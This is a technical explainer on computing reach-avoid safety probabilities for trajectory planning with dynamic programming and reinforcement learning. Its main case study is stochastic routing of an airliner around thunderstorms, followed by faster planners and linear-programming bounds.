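# Safe reinforcement learning and dynamic programming for aircraft and robot trajectories

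## How a trajectory's probability of safety is defined and computed

Trajectory planning means choosing a path for a vehicle, or a rule for steering it, so that it reaches its destination without entering a region where it could come to harm. Wind, moving obstacles and inexact controls make the outcome uncertain, so many planning methods work with the probability that the vehicle will arrive safely under each possible course of action. Dynamic programming calculates this probability by working backwards from the final moment through a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for a good steering rule by trial and error, in a simulator or on the vehicle itself. Engineers have applied these methods to airliners near thunderstorms, planetary landers, collision-avoidance equipment and test aircraft. In all this work, the amount of computation grows steeply with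 the number of variables, and a probability calculated from a model is only as accurate as the model.

An engineer could seek a guarantee of safety rather than a probability, by drawing a boundary around everything that might happen and keeping the vehicle outside it. This worst-case approach suits a vehicle with an opponent but can be far too pessimistic for wind. In *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development*, Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2018) object that such boundaries sacrifice performance to protect against very unlikely events, and that with many obstacles there may be no route left. A single-variable example in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference between worst-case and probabilistic results can be. If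 the worst permitted disturbance occurs at every step, the system never reaches its target unless it starts there, but if the disturbance is drawn at random, the system has a high probability of success from many other starting points.

### An aircraft as a Markov decision process

Take an airliner flying at constant altitude and airspeed. Its state is the set of variables that describe the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment: in the model of Hentzen and colleagues, two position coordinates and a heading, with the time step tracked alongside. An action is a command for the next step, here a left turn, a right turn or straight flight. Over a step of length δ, the east-west coordinate x becomes

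x + δ × (v cos λ + w) + noise,

where v is the airspeed, λ the heading and w the forecast wind along that axis. The noise stands for errors in the wind forecast and in the model. The north-south coordinate follows the same pattern, and the heading changes by the commanded turn plus a noise term of its own. A state and an action therefore determine a probability for each possible next state, and no single next state.

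This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft reached that state. Whether this condition holds depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state contains only position and heading, a gust that lasts several minutes violates the condition, because the wind in the last minute helps predict the wind in the next. Including the gust speed in the state fixes this but makes the state one variable larger.

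A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state and, in a problem with a time limit, at every time step. Unlike a route, which is one line on a map, a policy also covers everywhere the wind might push the aircraft.

### Working backwards from the time limit

The reach-avoid probability is the probability that a vehicle reaches a target set within a time limit without first entering an unsafe set. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write it as the average of a score that is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other. The score is a product in which each step before arrival contributes 1 if the vehicle is safe and 0 if it is not, so one unsafe step makes the score 0. The usual objective in a Markov decision process instead adds rewards or costs over the steps, so a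 large later reward can make up for an unsafe step. Kariotoglou and colleagues point out that many tasks fit such a sum poorly and are easier to pose as sets to reach and sets to avoid.

With three actions and 30 steps, there are about 2 × 10^14 possible command sequences, even without counting disturbances, which is too many to check one by one. Dynamic programming avoids the enumeration by working backwards from the final step. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive the backward step for the simpler task of staying inside a safe set until a final step N. Let V_t(s) be the probability of staying safe from step t onwards, given state s at step t. At step N, this probability is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. At step N−1, it is again 0 in an unsafe state. In a safe state, it is the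 average of the known values of V_N over the possible next states, because by the Markov property the probability of remaining safe afterwards depends only on the next state. Repeating this calculation for each earlier step gives the probabilities back to the present. Where there is a choice of action, the calculation uses the one with the highest average.

Adding a target gives the reach-avoid recursion, which Hentzen and colleagues use for aircraft:

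V_N(s) = 1 if s is in the target, and 0 otherwise.

V_t(s) = 1 if s is in the target. Elsewhere, V_t(s) = p_safe,t(s) × the maximum over actions of the expected V_(t+1).

The first line sets the deadline: an aircraft that has not reached the target by step N scores 0, however close it is. In the second line, the value in the target is 1 because the task ends on arrival and later storms no longer matter. The factor p_safe,t(s) is the probability that no storm covers the aircraft's position at step t, and it is 0 outside the permitted airspace. The expected V_(t+1) is the chance of success from the next step onwards, averaged over the states that the wind and the command may lead to. The maximum selects a command for each state and step, and together these commands form the policy. If the hazards have fixed, known positions, p_safe is always 0 or 1, and the recursion reduces to the three cases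 in Kariotoglou and colleagues' version: 1 in the target, 0 in the unsafe set, and the best expected value everywhere else.

Multiplying p_safe across steps assumes that the storm's presence at one step is independent of its presence at the next. Suppose a storm has a 0.10 chance of lying across a stretch of five steps, and blocks either all five or none. The true chance of a clear passage is 0.90, but the product is 0.90^5, or about 0.59. The product underestimates the safety of that stretch, which is cautious but can distort a comparison between routes. As before, the remedy is to add information to the state, here the storm's position.

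The version without a target is enough for tasks that have no destination, such as collision avoidance, which only requires keeping two aircraft apart. Schmid and Lygeros relate the two kinds of problem by proving that the highest achievable probability of reaching a set equals one minus the lowest achievable probability of staying outside it.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose an aircraft can take a direct route or a detour. On the direct route, it meets a storm with probability 0.20 and otherwise arrives on time. On the detour, it meets a storm with probability 0.05, and if it doesn't, it exceeds the time limit with probability 0.10.

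The calculation begins at the deadline, where V is 1 for an aircraft in the target and 0 for one that is late. One step earlier, an aircraft on the direct route has p_safe = 0.80 and is then certain to arrive, so its value is 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. On the detour, p_safe is 0.95 and the expected next value is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so the value is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. At the decision point, which is in clear air, the value is the larger of the two, 0.855, so the policy is to take the detour.

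If the chance of missing the limit on the detour rises to 0.20, perhaps because of a stronger headwind, the detour's value falls to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the policy switches to the direct route. The aircraft now accepts four times the storm risk, even though the storms have not changed, because the detour has become too slow.

| Second variant | Arrives safely and on time | Meets a storm | Arrives late |
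|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

### Three ways of stating safety

Whether the switch to the direct route is sensible depends on how the planner states the requirement. A planner who maximises the success probability uses only the first column of figures and treats a late arrival and a storm encounter as equally bad, since both score 0. This may be right for a drone that will crash when its battery runs out at the time limit. It is doubtful for an airliner, because missing the time limit may cause only a delay, while Hentzen and colleagues list heavy turbulence, hail, severe icing and lightning among the dangers of a storm.

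A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay below a stated limit while the planner minimises something else, such as fuel. Suppose failure means a storm encounter. With a limit of 0.10, the direct route is ruled out and the aircraft takes the detour, although it arrives on time less often. With a limit of 0.25, both routes are allowed, and the planner chooses between them on fuel or punctuality. With a limit of 0.01, neither route is allowed, so the planner needs another rule. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises cost among the policies that meet the threshold where any exist, and elsewhere gives priority to raising the reach-avoid probability. The choice of route also depends on which events count as failure. If lateness counts too, the direct route fails with probability 0.20 and the detour with 0.24, so a limit of 0.22 excludes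 the detour.

In reinforcement learning, the usual counterpart of the chance constraint is the constrained MDP. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines it as a problem in which the policy minimises one expected cumulative cost while keeping others under fixed thresholds. An expected cost equals the probability of failure if each trajectory incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 when it first enters the unsafe set and no other cost. Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it even if some flights exceed the limit. For example, a policy that picks the direct route with probability 1/3 has an overall storm probability of 0.10, exactly at the limit, and arrives on time slightly more often than one that always takes the detour, but passengers on flights that take the direct route still face a risk of 0.20.

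The remaining option is to assign a reward of 1 for arrival and a penalty c for a storm encounter. The direct route then has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20c, and the detour 0.76 − 0.05c. The detour has the higher value when 0.15c exceeds 0.04, which means c is above about 0.27. With c = 0, this method reduces to the maximum-success rule.

A penalty is easy to compute with because it fits the ordinary additive form, but it doesn't cap the risk. Suppose c = 1, well above the threshold, and the detour's chance of missing the limit rises further, to 0.50. The direct route is now worth 0.60 and the detour 0.425, so the aircraft takes the direct route despite its 0.20 chance of a storm. The constraint, with its limit of 0.10, would have kept it on the detour. This supports the position of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats safety in such applications as a design requirement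 rather than an optional penalty. However, a constraint treats a risk just under the limit the same as one far below it, and someone has to justify the limit. Planetary landing has been one of the main applications of methods for solving chance-constrained problems.

### The curse of dimensionality

Position and heading are continuous, so a computer calculates V_t(s) at a finite number of points per variable and stores the values in a table. The size of the table grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 100 points per variable, the three variables of one aircraft give 100^3, or 10^6, states, and the six variables of two aircraft give 10^12. At eight bytes per value, the first table takes 8 megabytes for each time step and the second takes 8 terabytes. The calculation also has to go through every action and every likely next state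 for each entry.

A coarser grid shrinks the table but reduces accuracy. Halving the spacing between points multiplies the table's size by 8 for three variables and by 64 for six, so improving accuracy takes more computation as variables are added. Kariotoglou and colleagues note that grid methods come with explicit error bounds under suitable smoothness conditions, but the size of the table limits their use. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) puts the practical limit at about four or five state variables, unless the problem has a special structure that simplifies the computation. A realistic model of a manoeuvring aircraft, which includes altitude, speed, attitude and rates of rotation, is well past that limit.

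### Reinforcement learning as a sampled approximation

In *A Tutorial on Linear Function Approximators for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, Geramifard, Walsh and colleagues (2013) use dynamic programming when the designer has a model and reinforcement learning (RL) when the designer does not. A large state space is another reason to choose RL, because even with a perfect model, a planner may have to consider only the states that a vehicle actually visits.

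The method of Fontanari and colleagues keeps the logic of the recursion and replaces the exact average by samples. It runs a given policy in a simulator and records pairs consisting of a state s and the state s′ that followed. For each pair it moves the current estimate a little towards a target value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (target value − V(s)).

The target value is 1 if s is in the target set, 0 if s is unsafe, and the current estimate V(s′) otherwise. Each update moves V(s) toward the target value by a fraction α of the difference, where α is the learning rate. If V(s) is 0.80, α is 0.1 and the next state's estimate is 0.90, V(s) rises to 0.81. If the next state's estimate is 0, V(s) drops to 0.72. Over many samples, these updates average out to the expectation in the recursion. A neural network stores the estimates, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states,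 and no grid is needed. The procedure does not require a formula for the vehicle's motion or a description of the noise. It evaluates an existing policy and does not search for a better one.

Hoshino and Nakahira show that the reach-avoid probability, a score built from products, can also be written as an expected sum of rewards, the form that standard RL algorithms that search for a policy require. They add the remaining time to the state, freeze the vehicle as soon as it enters the target or the unsafe set, and give a reward of 1 if the vehicle is in the target when time runs out. Each trajectory then receives either 1 or 0, so the expected total reward is exactly the reach-avoid probability.

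The equality holds for the true value, but training produces an estimate. Hoshino and Nakahira stress that standard RL corrects its estimates only along sampled trajectories and offers no bound on the error elsewhere. Fontanari and colleagues trained one version of their network on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an unsafe set but no target. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the roughly one in four that were safe. This happened because, without a target, no state is assigned a value of 1, so an estimate of 0 everywhere satisfies the update rule.

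With the target restored, the method did much better. One test was a simulated race between two drones with 12 state variables in total, for which a grid of 100 points per variable would have 10^24 entries. To check whether the network correctly identified states with a success probability of at least 0.99, the team ran 4,000 direct simulations from each of 1,000 states. The most serious error is a missed alarm, in which the network rates a state as meeting this threshold when it does not. At the standard settings, the network had fewer missed alarms than a learned worst-case method. However, the method was slow, taking nearly three hours of computing time for the drones and about eight and a half for Hopper.

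Using the estimate to protect a moving robot was harder. Fontanari and colleagues let a fast policy control Hopper and switched to a more careful backup policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. With noise at the level of the training data, the robot completed 97.2% of its runs, compared with 90.8% without the switch. With stronger noise, the figures were 91.0% and 83.1%. The switch helped, but the robot still fell short of the intended 99%. The researchers believe this happened because the fast policy led the robot into states unlike those in the training data. If so, an estimate that is good on average over its test states can still be poor in the states that a different policy reaches.

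No finite number of simulation runs can confirm a safety probability of exactly 1. Fontanari and colleagues chose 0.99 partly because higher levels need many more runs to confirm. Even after 4,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as about 0.00075 at 95% confidence, or one failure in roughly 1,300 runs. This bound also assumes that the simulator is accurate.

### The problem of safe exploration

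Besides exactness, RL gives up safety during learning, because the learner has to try an action to find out what it does. Much of the theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) rejects this assumption for most physical systems because they would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) drops the assumption in very general environments, reaches a bleak result for the learner, and proposes leaving exploration to a mentor.

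Less drastic remedies restrict the learner to what it can safely try. The 2012 paper allows only exploration policies that preserve the ability to return, even though this may make exploration less efficient. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states and actions known to be safe and works outwards, assuming that safety changes smoothly between neighbouring states. That assumption might not hold where safety changes abruptly, as when a wing stalls. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes another approach, in which an added layer replaces each risky command with the closest safe one. This was an early form of what engineers now call a safety filter. Each remedy relies on prior knowledge of a way back, of how smoothly safety changes, or of how to test whether a command is safe, and it stops protecting the learner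 where that knowledge is wrong.

For these reasons, it matters where the learning takes place. In a simulator, a crash wastes only a few seconds of computing, so the learner can explore freely. Engineers can then freeze the policy, test it and install it, and the remaining risk comes from differences between the simulator and the real vehicle. Learning on the vehicle removes those differences because the data come from real flight. But every exploratory command then moves a real control surface, and the policy changes during the flight, so an hour after take-off the vehicle is no longer using the policy that the engineers tested.

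## Routing an airliner around thunderstorms

Hentzen and colleagues applied the reach-avoid recursion to an airliner crossing a stormy region of eastern Spain. Their planner is meant for the last hour before an aircraft would meet the weather, when pilots and controllers usually study a radar or satellite picture and work out a detour by hand, which adds to their workload. American Airlines spent two years testing Dynamic Weather Routes, a tool that automatically searches for small corrections to a flight plan, but Hentzen and colleagues note that it does not account for uncertainty in the forecast.

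Some earlier planners did account for uncertainty in how storms develop. Kamgarpour and colleagues (2010) took a worst-case approach, drawing fixed boundaries around the regions that storms might reach. Nilim and colleagues (2002) used a Markov decision process in which storms changed at random, with probabilities estimated from historical data. However, they minimised delay rather than the chance of meeting a storm, and they assumed the probabilities stayed the same over time.

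Hentzen and colleagues' planner uses mathematics from *A Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem with Random Obstacles* by Summers, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2011). Previous work on reach-avoid problems had assumed that the unsafe set was known and did not move. Summers and colleagues let it change randomly over time and showed that dynamic programming still gives the best policy. The factor p_safe in the recursion comes from this extension, but it still had to be calculated from real forecasts.

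### From forecast files to a storm map

Every ten minutes, Spain's meteorological agency, AEMET, issues a nowcast, a very short-range forecast extrapolated from current observations. Each file lists the current storm cells with their position, size, speed and direction, and gives the expected centre of each cell at ten-minute intervals for the next hour. It does not predict how large the cells will be or how far off the predicted centres might be.

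Hentzen and colleagues estimated both from 720 nowcast files dated 15 to 19 December 2016, by comparing each forecast with the later files. They stopped at 40 minutes because many cells had disappeared by then, leaving too little data for longer forecasts. The errors in the centre positions fitted a logistic distribution better than a normal one. The logistic distribution has heavier tails, which matters for safety because a large error means that a storm is far from its forecast position. It gives errors of more than three standard deviations a probability of about 0.9%, roughly three times the figure for a normal distribution.

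The team also modeled the change in a cell's width and height from one step to the next with logistic distributions. Large cells grow and shrink faster than small ones, so the spread of these distributions increases with cell size.

The program simulates one possible future by adding a random position error to each cell's forecast centre and random growth or decay to the cell's current width and height. This gives a rectangle for every cell at every time step.

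Hentzen and colleagues group these rectangles rather than treating each as a separate obstacle, because an aircraft dodging individual cells would have to turn every few minutes, which is unrealistic in controlled airspace, and because cells split, merge and appear where the nowcast shows none. They use K-means clustering, a standard method, to group cells that are close together and moving in similar directions, and enclose each group in the smallest ellipse that contains it. They repeat the simulation 100 or 500 times. If 35 of 100 simulated ellipses for a cluster cover a point at 30 minutes, the probability that the cluster covers that point is 0.35.

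The last step combines the clusters. If p_1, p_2 and so on are the probabilities that each cluster covers the point, the probability that at least one of them does is

p_storm = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × …

and p_safe is 1 − p_storm. The calculation produces one such value for every map point and time step.

### Two flights on 19 December

The airliner flies at 792 km/h, so it covers 26.4 km in each two-minute step. The forecast wind is uniform and constant, and random noise changes the distance covered by at most about 1.7 km in 95% of steps. The article gives two turn rates that differ by a factor of nine, so it is unclear how sharply the simulated aircraft turns.

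Both flights use the nowcast issued at 10:30 UTC on 19 December 2016 and head for the same target, a square 20 km across. After computing each policy, the team simulated 10,000 flights with different random disturbances and checked them against the storms radar observed.

| Flight | Grid | Time limit | Average flight time | Computed probability of success | Successful simulated flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
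| 1 | Coarse | 40 min | 30.4 min | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | Fine | 40 min | 29.6 min | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | Fine | 40 min | 38.0 min | 0.56 | 88% |
| 2 | Fine | 60 min | 39.0 min | 1.00 | 95% |

Flight 1 starts 340 km from the target, about 26 minutes in a straight line. The aircraft heads directly for the target, then turns to pass through a gap between two storm clusters, and then turns back toward the target. On the fine grid it passes closer to the storms and arrives a little earlier, because the map shows more of the airspace as safe.

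Flight 2 starts 455 km away. With the forecast wind partly against it, a straight flight takes just over 35 minutes, so a 40-minute limit allows a detour of only about 60 km. That is too short to go around the storms, so the policy sends the aircraft through areas where the model predicts them. With a 60-minute limit, the aircraft passes north of the clusters.

Hentzen and colleagues defend the first of these policies on the grounds that missing a time or fuel limit could be catastrophic. That is true of an aircraft about to run out of fuel, but they chose the 40-minute limit because it was the longest period for which they considered the forecasts usable. The aircraft therefore accepted a large predicted storm risk to meet a deadline unrelated to fuel. The northern route takes 39 minutes on average, so a slightly later deadline might have avoided the problem.

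### Why 88% does not contradict 0.56

For Flight 2 with the 40-minute limit, the model predicted success in 56% of cases, but 88% of the simulated flights succeeded. Hentzen and colleagues explain that some aircraft flew through areas where the model had predicted storms that did not appear. They regard the difference as extra caution in the prediction that does not reduce safety.

However, the two numbers measure different things. The computed probability averages over many ways the storms could develop, whereas the 10,000 simulated flights all faced the storms that occurred on 19 December and differed only in the disturbances to the aircraft.

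Suppose storms block the route in 36% of possible futures, so that no flight can succeed, and 88% of flights arrive on time when the route is open. The overall probability of success is then 0.64 × 0.88, or about 0.56, but on any day when the route is open, 88% of simulated flights succeed. A perfectly accurate model could therefore produce both numbers that the team found. This explanation also fits the article's account that the aircraft avoided every observed storm and that the failures came from not reaching the target.

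The prediction may still be too cautious because the planner counts an aircraft as unsafe anywhere inside an ellipse, including the clear air between cells. An aircraft can fly safely through those gaps in the simulation, which counts a failure only if the aircraft hits an observed cell.

### Do the independence assumptions err on the safe side?

The formula that combines the clusters assumes that they cover a point independently of one another. Hentzen and colleagues argue that any error from this assumption makes the planner more cautious, because a point covered by one cluster is more likely to be covered by another. Suppose two clusters each have a 0.30 chance of covering a point. The formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51 that at least one covers it. If the two clusters always cover the point together, the true probability is 0.30, so the formula overstates the danger.

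The argument fails when the clusters are negatively correlated. Suppose a point lies in the gap between a western and an eastern cluster, and the forecast has misjudged the wind that carries both. If both clusters drift further east than expected, the western one may cover the point while the eastern one moves away from it, and if both drift further west, the eastern one may cover it instead. The two clusters then never cover the point at the same time, and the true probability is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, which is higher than the formula's 0.51. Hentzen and colleagues mention that forecast errors may depend on conditions such as a strong wind in one direction. Flight 1 passes through such a gap between two clusters.

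The recursion also assumes independence between time steps, so it counts a persistent storm once for every step. In Flight 2, a storm with a 0.085 chance of blocking five consecutive steps would account for all of the 36% storm risk in the illustration above, because 1 − 0.915^5 is about 0.36.

Here too, multiplying the probabilities can overstate safety. Suppose a storm is certain to block one of two places on the route, and each is equally likely. Each place has p_safe = 0.50, so the product is 0.25, yet an aircraft that flies through both places is certain to meet the storm. Multiplying understates safety when the main uncertainty is whether there will be a storm, and overstates it when the main uncertainty is where along the route the storm will be.

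Including the storms in the state, as Nilim and colleagues did, would remove the problem and let the policy respond as the storms develop. Hentzen and colleagues' policy adjusts when wind pushes the aircraft off course, but it uses the original storm map for the whole flight, even if the pilot can see that a gap has closed. However, including the storms would make the table far larger. Even if each of the 12 clusters on the coarse grid could only be present or absent, the 2^12, or 4,096, combinations would increase the table from about 30,000 states to about 121 million.

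### The flights that failed despite a prediction of 1.00

With the 60-minute limit, by contrast, the model was too optimistic. It computed a success probability of 1.00, but only 95% of simulated flights succeeded according to the article's table, or 94% according to its text. Extra caution therefore cannot explain this result. The simulation was also the easier test, since an aircraft could cross an ellipse without failing as long as it missed the cells inside.

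With 10,000 flights, chance variation in the success rate is only a few tenths of a percentage point, so bad luck with the aircraft disturbances is not the cause, but bad luck with the weather could be. A probability that rounds to 1.00 allows an average failure rate of up to 0.5%, so storm patterns that cause 5% or more of flights to fail can occur at most one time in ten. The result is therefore evidence against the model, but one day is not enough to be conclusive.

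Hentzen and colleagues do not say how the unsuccessful flights failed. Lateness seems unlikely to account for many of them, because the average flight took 39 minutes out of the 60 allowed. Several features of the method could make it too optimistic:

- The planner checks for storms only at the end of each two-minute step, and a small cell could fit into the 26 km between two checks.
- Points on the fine grid are 11 to 14 km apart, so the computed path can differ from the simulated one by several kilometres.
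- A storm that forms away from existing cells appears in none of the simulated futures.
- If none of the 500 simulated ellipses covers a point, the planner treats the point as completely safe, although the true storm probability there could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

Flights that lasted longer than 40 minutes also relied on forecasts whose errors the team had not analysed.

The team probably tested the model on a day they had also used to build it. Nowcasts arrive every ten minutes, so 720 files make up exactly five days, and the stated dates include 19 December, the test day. This may have little effect on the results, because the team fitted only simple distributions rather than modelling each storm in detail. But the test does not show how the model performs in weather outside the data used to build it, such as summer storms or storms in another region.

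A proper test would need many separate storm situations. If an aircraft flew through 300 of them without a failure, the failure rate would be below about 1% at 95% confidence. Simulating 10,000 flights through the same storms cannot replace this test, because it does not reduce the largest source of uncertainty.

### Twenty-five minutes of computing for a ten-minute forecast

Hentzen and colleagues ran the planner in Matlab on an Intel Core i7 processor with 16 GB of memory, which was typical for a laptop in 2018.

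| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points (two positions and heading) | 33 × 28 × 32 | 66 × 56 × 32 |
| States | 29,568 | 118,272 |
| Simulated futures | 100 | 500 |
| Clusters | 12 | 18 |
| Time to compute the storm map | 279 s | 7,016 s |
| Time to compute the policy | 1,196 s | 9,101 s |
| Total | 1,475 s (about 25 min) | 16,117 s (about 4.5 h) |

A new nowcast arrives every 600 seconds. By the time the policy is ready on the coarse grid, two newer nowcasts have come out, and an aircraft on Flight 1 would be nearly at its destination. On the fine grid, 26 have come out, and most of the original storms no longer exist, since a typical thunderstorm cell lasts about 30 minutes.

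The coarse grid is quicker but very rough. Its points are 23 to 28 km apart, so the aircraft moves only about one grid point per step, and the 20 km target is smaller than the space between points. Doubling the number of points in each horizontal direction quadruples the number of states, but computing the policy took 7.6 times as long. Adding 20 altitude levels to the fine grid would make the policy calculation take at least 20 times as long, or about two days.

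Hentzen and colleagues conclude that the planner is too slow to use in flight. They suggest using it to plan further ahead and as a benchmark for faster methods, and name graphics processors as one way to speed it up. Newer hardware would shorten the computation times, but they would still grow just as quickly as variables are added. *Stochastic system controller synthesis for reachability specifications encoded by random sets* (Summers, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up to the 2011 theory, reduces the computation for problems with many variables when the random sets have a special structure.

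### Faster planners that solve a narrower problem

Members of the same group later developed faster planners, mostly by no longer computing a policy. González-Arribas, Soler and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Aircraft Trajectory Planning under Uncertain Convective Environments with Optimal Control*, compute a single route that the aircraft follows however the storms develop. They accept that a policy performs better, because it can use information that arrives during the flight. They prefer a fixed route because controllers handling several aircraft in bad weather need to know where each one will go.

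Their method starts with a rough route and improves it step by step, so it needs no grid of aircraft states. The aircraft model can therefore be more realistic, with changing speed, banked turns and fuel consumption. The objective adds the fuel burned to a penalty for the expected time in storms. Their test penalized each second in a storm as much as burning 10 kg of fuel.

This objective does not multiply probabilities across time steps, so it avoids the independence assumption. However, it gives the same penalty to a 10% chance of spending ten minutes in a storm as to the certainty of spending one minute there. Because the penalty depends on time, flying faster through a risky area also reduces it, but pilots should avoid high speed in turbulence, so the team had to add a speed limit.

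In a test based on storms near the Canary Islands on 16 November 2017, each run of the optimiser usually took less than 30 seconds of processor time. But the optimiser improves a route step by step, so it can settle on one that is better than similar routes but not the best available. González-Arribas and colleagues started it from 3,400 random routes, and only 4.4% led to the best route they found. At that rate, a planner needs about 67 starts for a 95% chance of finding that route, which could take around half an hour on one processor. The starts are independent, so many processors could share the work. A planner could also accept a slightly worse route, since 64% of the starts led to one whose total cost was only 12 kg of fuel higher.

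González-Arribas and colleagues also tested their storm forecasts more thoroughly than Hentzen and colleagues had. They used satellite data from ten days in March 2017 and set some of it aside for testing. The model gives a random point with a storm a higher probability than a random point without one about 95% of the time. The team warns that this figure overstates the model's skill, because much of the map is far from any storm and easy to classify. The measure also depends only on how the points are ranked, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, even though a planner using the halved probabilities would underestimate the risk by half.

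### Searching with a random tree

A second line of work uses a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a method that picks random points on the map and connects them to a growing network of routes from the starting point. *GPU-Accelerated RRT for Flight Planning Considering Ensemble Forecasting of Thunderstorms* (Andrés, González-Arribas and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to an ensemble, a set of equally likely forecasts. The planner checks each new leg of a route against every forecast and keeps the leg only if the total risk from the start stays under a limit, which is a chance constraint. It looks for the shortest route that meets this constraint.

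The planner adds the risks of a route's legs to get the risk of the route. With 20 forecasts and a limit of 10%, a route may cross a storm at most twice across all the forecasts. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the sum does not understate the risk, whether or not the storms are independent. If a storm is certain to block one of two places on the route, each with probability 0.50, the sum is 1, and the planner rejects the route that the multiplication rule would have rated at 0.25.

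The planner is more cautious than necessary about persistent storms. If a storm in just one of the 20 forecasts lies across three consecutive legs of a route, the planner counts it three times and rejects the route, even though only 5% of the forecasts show a storm there. The planner could avoid this by recording which forecasts' storms a route has already crossed and counting each forecast only once.

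Checking legs against storms took most of the computing time, and the checks are independent, so a graphics processor can do them all at once. For a search with 1,000 random points and 20 forecasts, Andrés and colleagues reduced the time from 120.6 hours to 122.9 seconds. Part of this improvement may be because the original program was inefficient, since it needed almost three seconds to check one leg.

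The following year, Andrés, González-Arribas and colleagues (2021) made the search more efficient in *Informed scenario-based RRT\* for aircraft trajectory planning under ensemble forecasting of thunderstorms*. Once the planner has found a route, it ignores any point too far away to be on a shorter route. About 300 random points were then enough to find a good solution, which took around ten seconds. After 1,000 points, the routes were only 1.3% to 2.0% longer than the direct path, which ran into a storm in every forecast.

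Ten seconds is well within the ten minutes between nowcasts, but the tree planner solves a simpler problem than the one that took Hentzen and colleagues 25 minutes. It finds one route between two points, with no wind disturbance, and in the 2020 test the storms did not move. Hentzen and colleagues computed the best action for every position, heading and time step, with moving storms and an uncertain flight path. The tree planner's speed partly makes up for its simplifications, because it can replan with each new forecast and so respond to changes in the storms.

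The 10% limit also depends on the quality of the ensemble. Weather services did not yet produce ensembles detailed enough to show individual storms, so Andrés and colleagues generated their own from a probability map for a single storm situation. With 20 forecasts, the estimated risk can change only in steps of 5%, which is too coarse to show that a route has a risk as low as one in a thousand.

In 2022, the group moved to a method that starts with a planned route and improves it through random changes. Andres, González-Arribas and colleagues (2022) used it to balance flight time against fuel while avoiding storms. *Multi-Aircraft Trajectory Deformation for Uncertain Thunderstorm Avoidance and Conflict Resolution* (Andres, Soler and colleagues, 2022) applied it to several aircraft at once, which must avoid each other as well as the storms.

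None of these planners has guided a real flight through a storm in the published tests. *Robust flight planning impact assessment* (García Heras, Soler and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It tested routes planned to avoid stormy areas in an air traffic simulator with observed wind and storms. When a simulated aircraft met a storm, a separate program could change its route, much as a pilot would. The aircraft met fewer storms and their flights were more predictable, but they used more fuel and took longer.

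## Computing the safety probability without a full grid

The thunderstorm planner took 25 minutes to handle an aircraft with three state variables, and most of the faster planners saved time by not computing a policy. Other researchers have kept the policy and looked for ways to find its probability of success with less computation. They work with the value function, V_t(s), which is the highest achievable probability of success from state s at step t. Some describe this function with a few hundred adjustable numbers, some simplify the vehicle's behaviour until a small grid is enough, and some train a neural network to approximate it. Depending on the method, the result can be exact, a bound on a known side of the true value, or an estimate that could be wrong in either direction.

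### The value function as a linear program

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones. Kariotoglou and colleagues use a linear program for each backward step of the recursion. The recursion sets V_t(s) to the largest expected value of V_(t+1) among the available actions. The linear program instead requires V_t(s) to be at least as large as each of these expected values, and then makes it as small as possible:

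minimise the total of V_t(s) over all safe states outside the target,

subject to V_t(s) ≥ expected V_(t+1), for every such state s and every action.

In the earlier choice between two routes, the expected values were 0.80 for the direct route and 0.855 for the detour. The smallest number at least as large as both is 0.855, which is also the value the recursion gives.

The full program is therefore exact, but with continuous variables it has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. Kariotoglou and colleagues first reduce the unknowns to M weights by writing V_t as a weighted sum of M basis functions, which are fixed, bell-shaped and centred on random points. Bell-shaped functions also give exact formulas for the expected values when the noise is Gaussian and the safe and target sets consist of boxes.

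With fewer unknowns, the program can overestimate the probability of success but never underestimate it. Suppose two states have true values of 0.855 and 0.30, and the only basis function is a constant, so both states get the same value. That value must be at least 0.855 to satisfy the first state's inequalities, which is far above the second state's true value. More basis functions allow a closer fit, but any function that satisfies every inequality lies on or above the true value function. The upper bound also holds at earlier steps, because overestimating V_(t+1) can only raise the expected values that bound V_t from below.

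An upper bound on the safety probability can rule out a design. If the program returns 0.70, no policy can reach 0.99, so the designer has to change the vehicle or the task. But if it returns 0.99, the best policy might still achieve only 0.60.

Schmid and Lygeros also give a corresponding program for the lowest probability of staying safe under any policy. It maximises V_t with the inequalities reversed, so restricting V_t to basis functions gives a lower bound on that probability. If the program allows only the action that a chosen policy would take in each state, it gives a lower bound on that policy's probability of staying safe.

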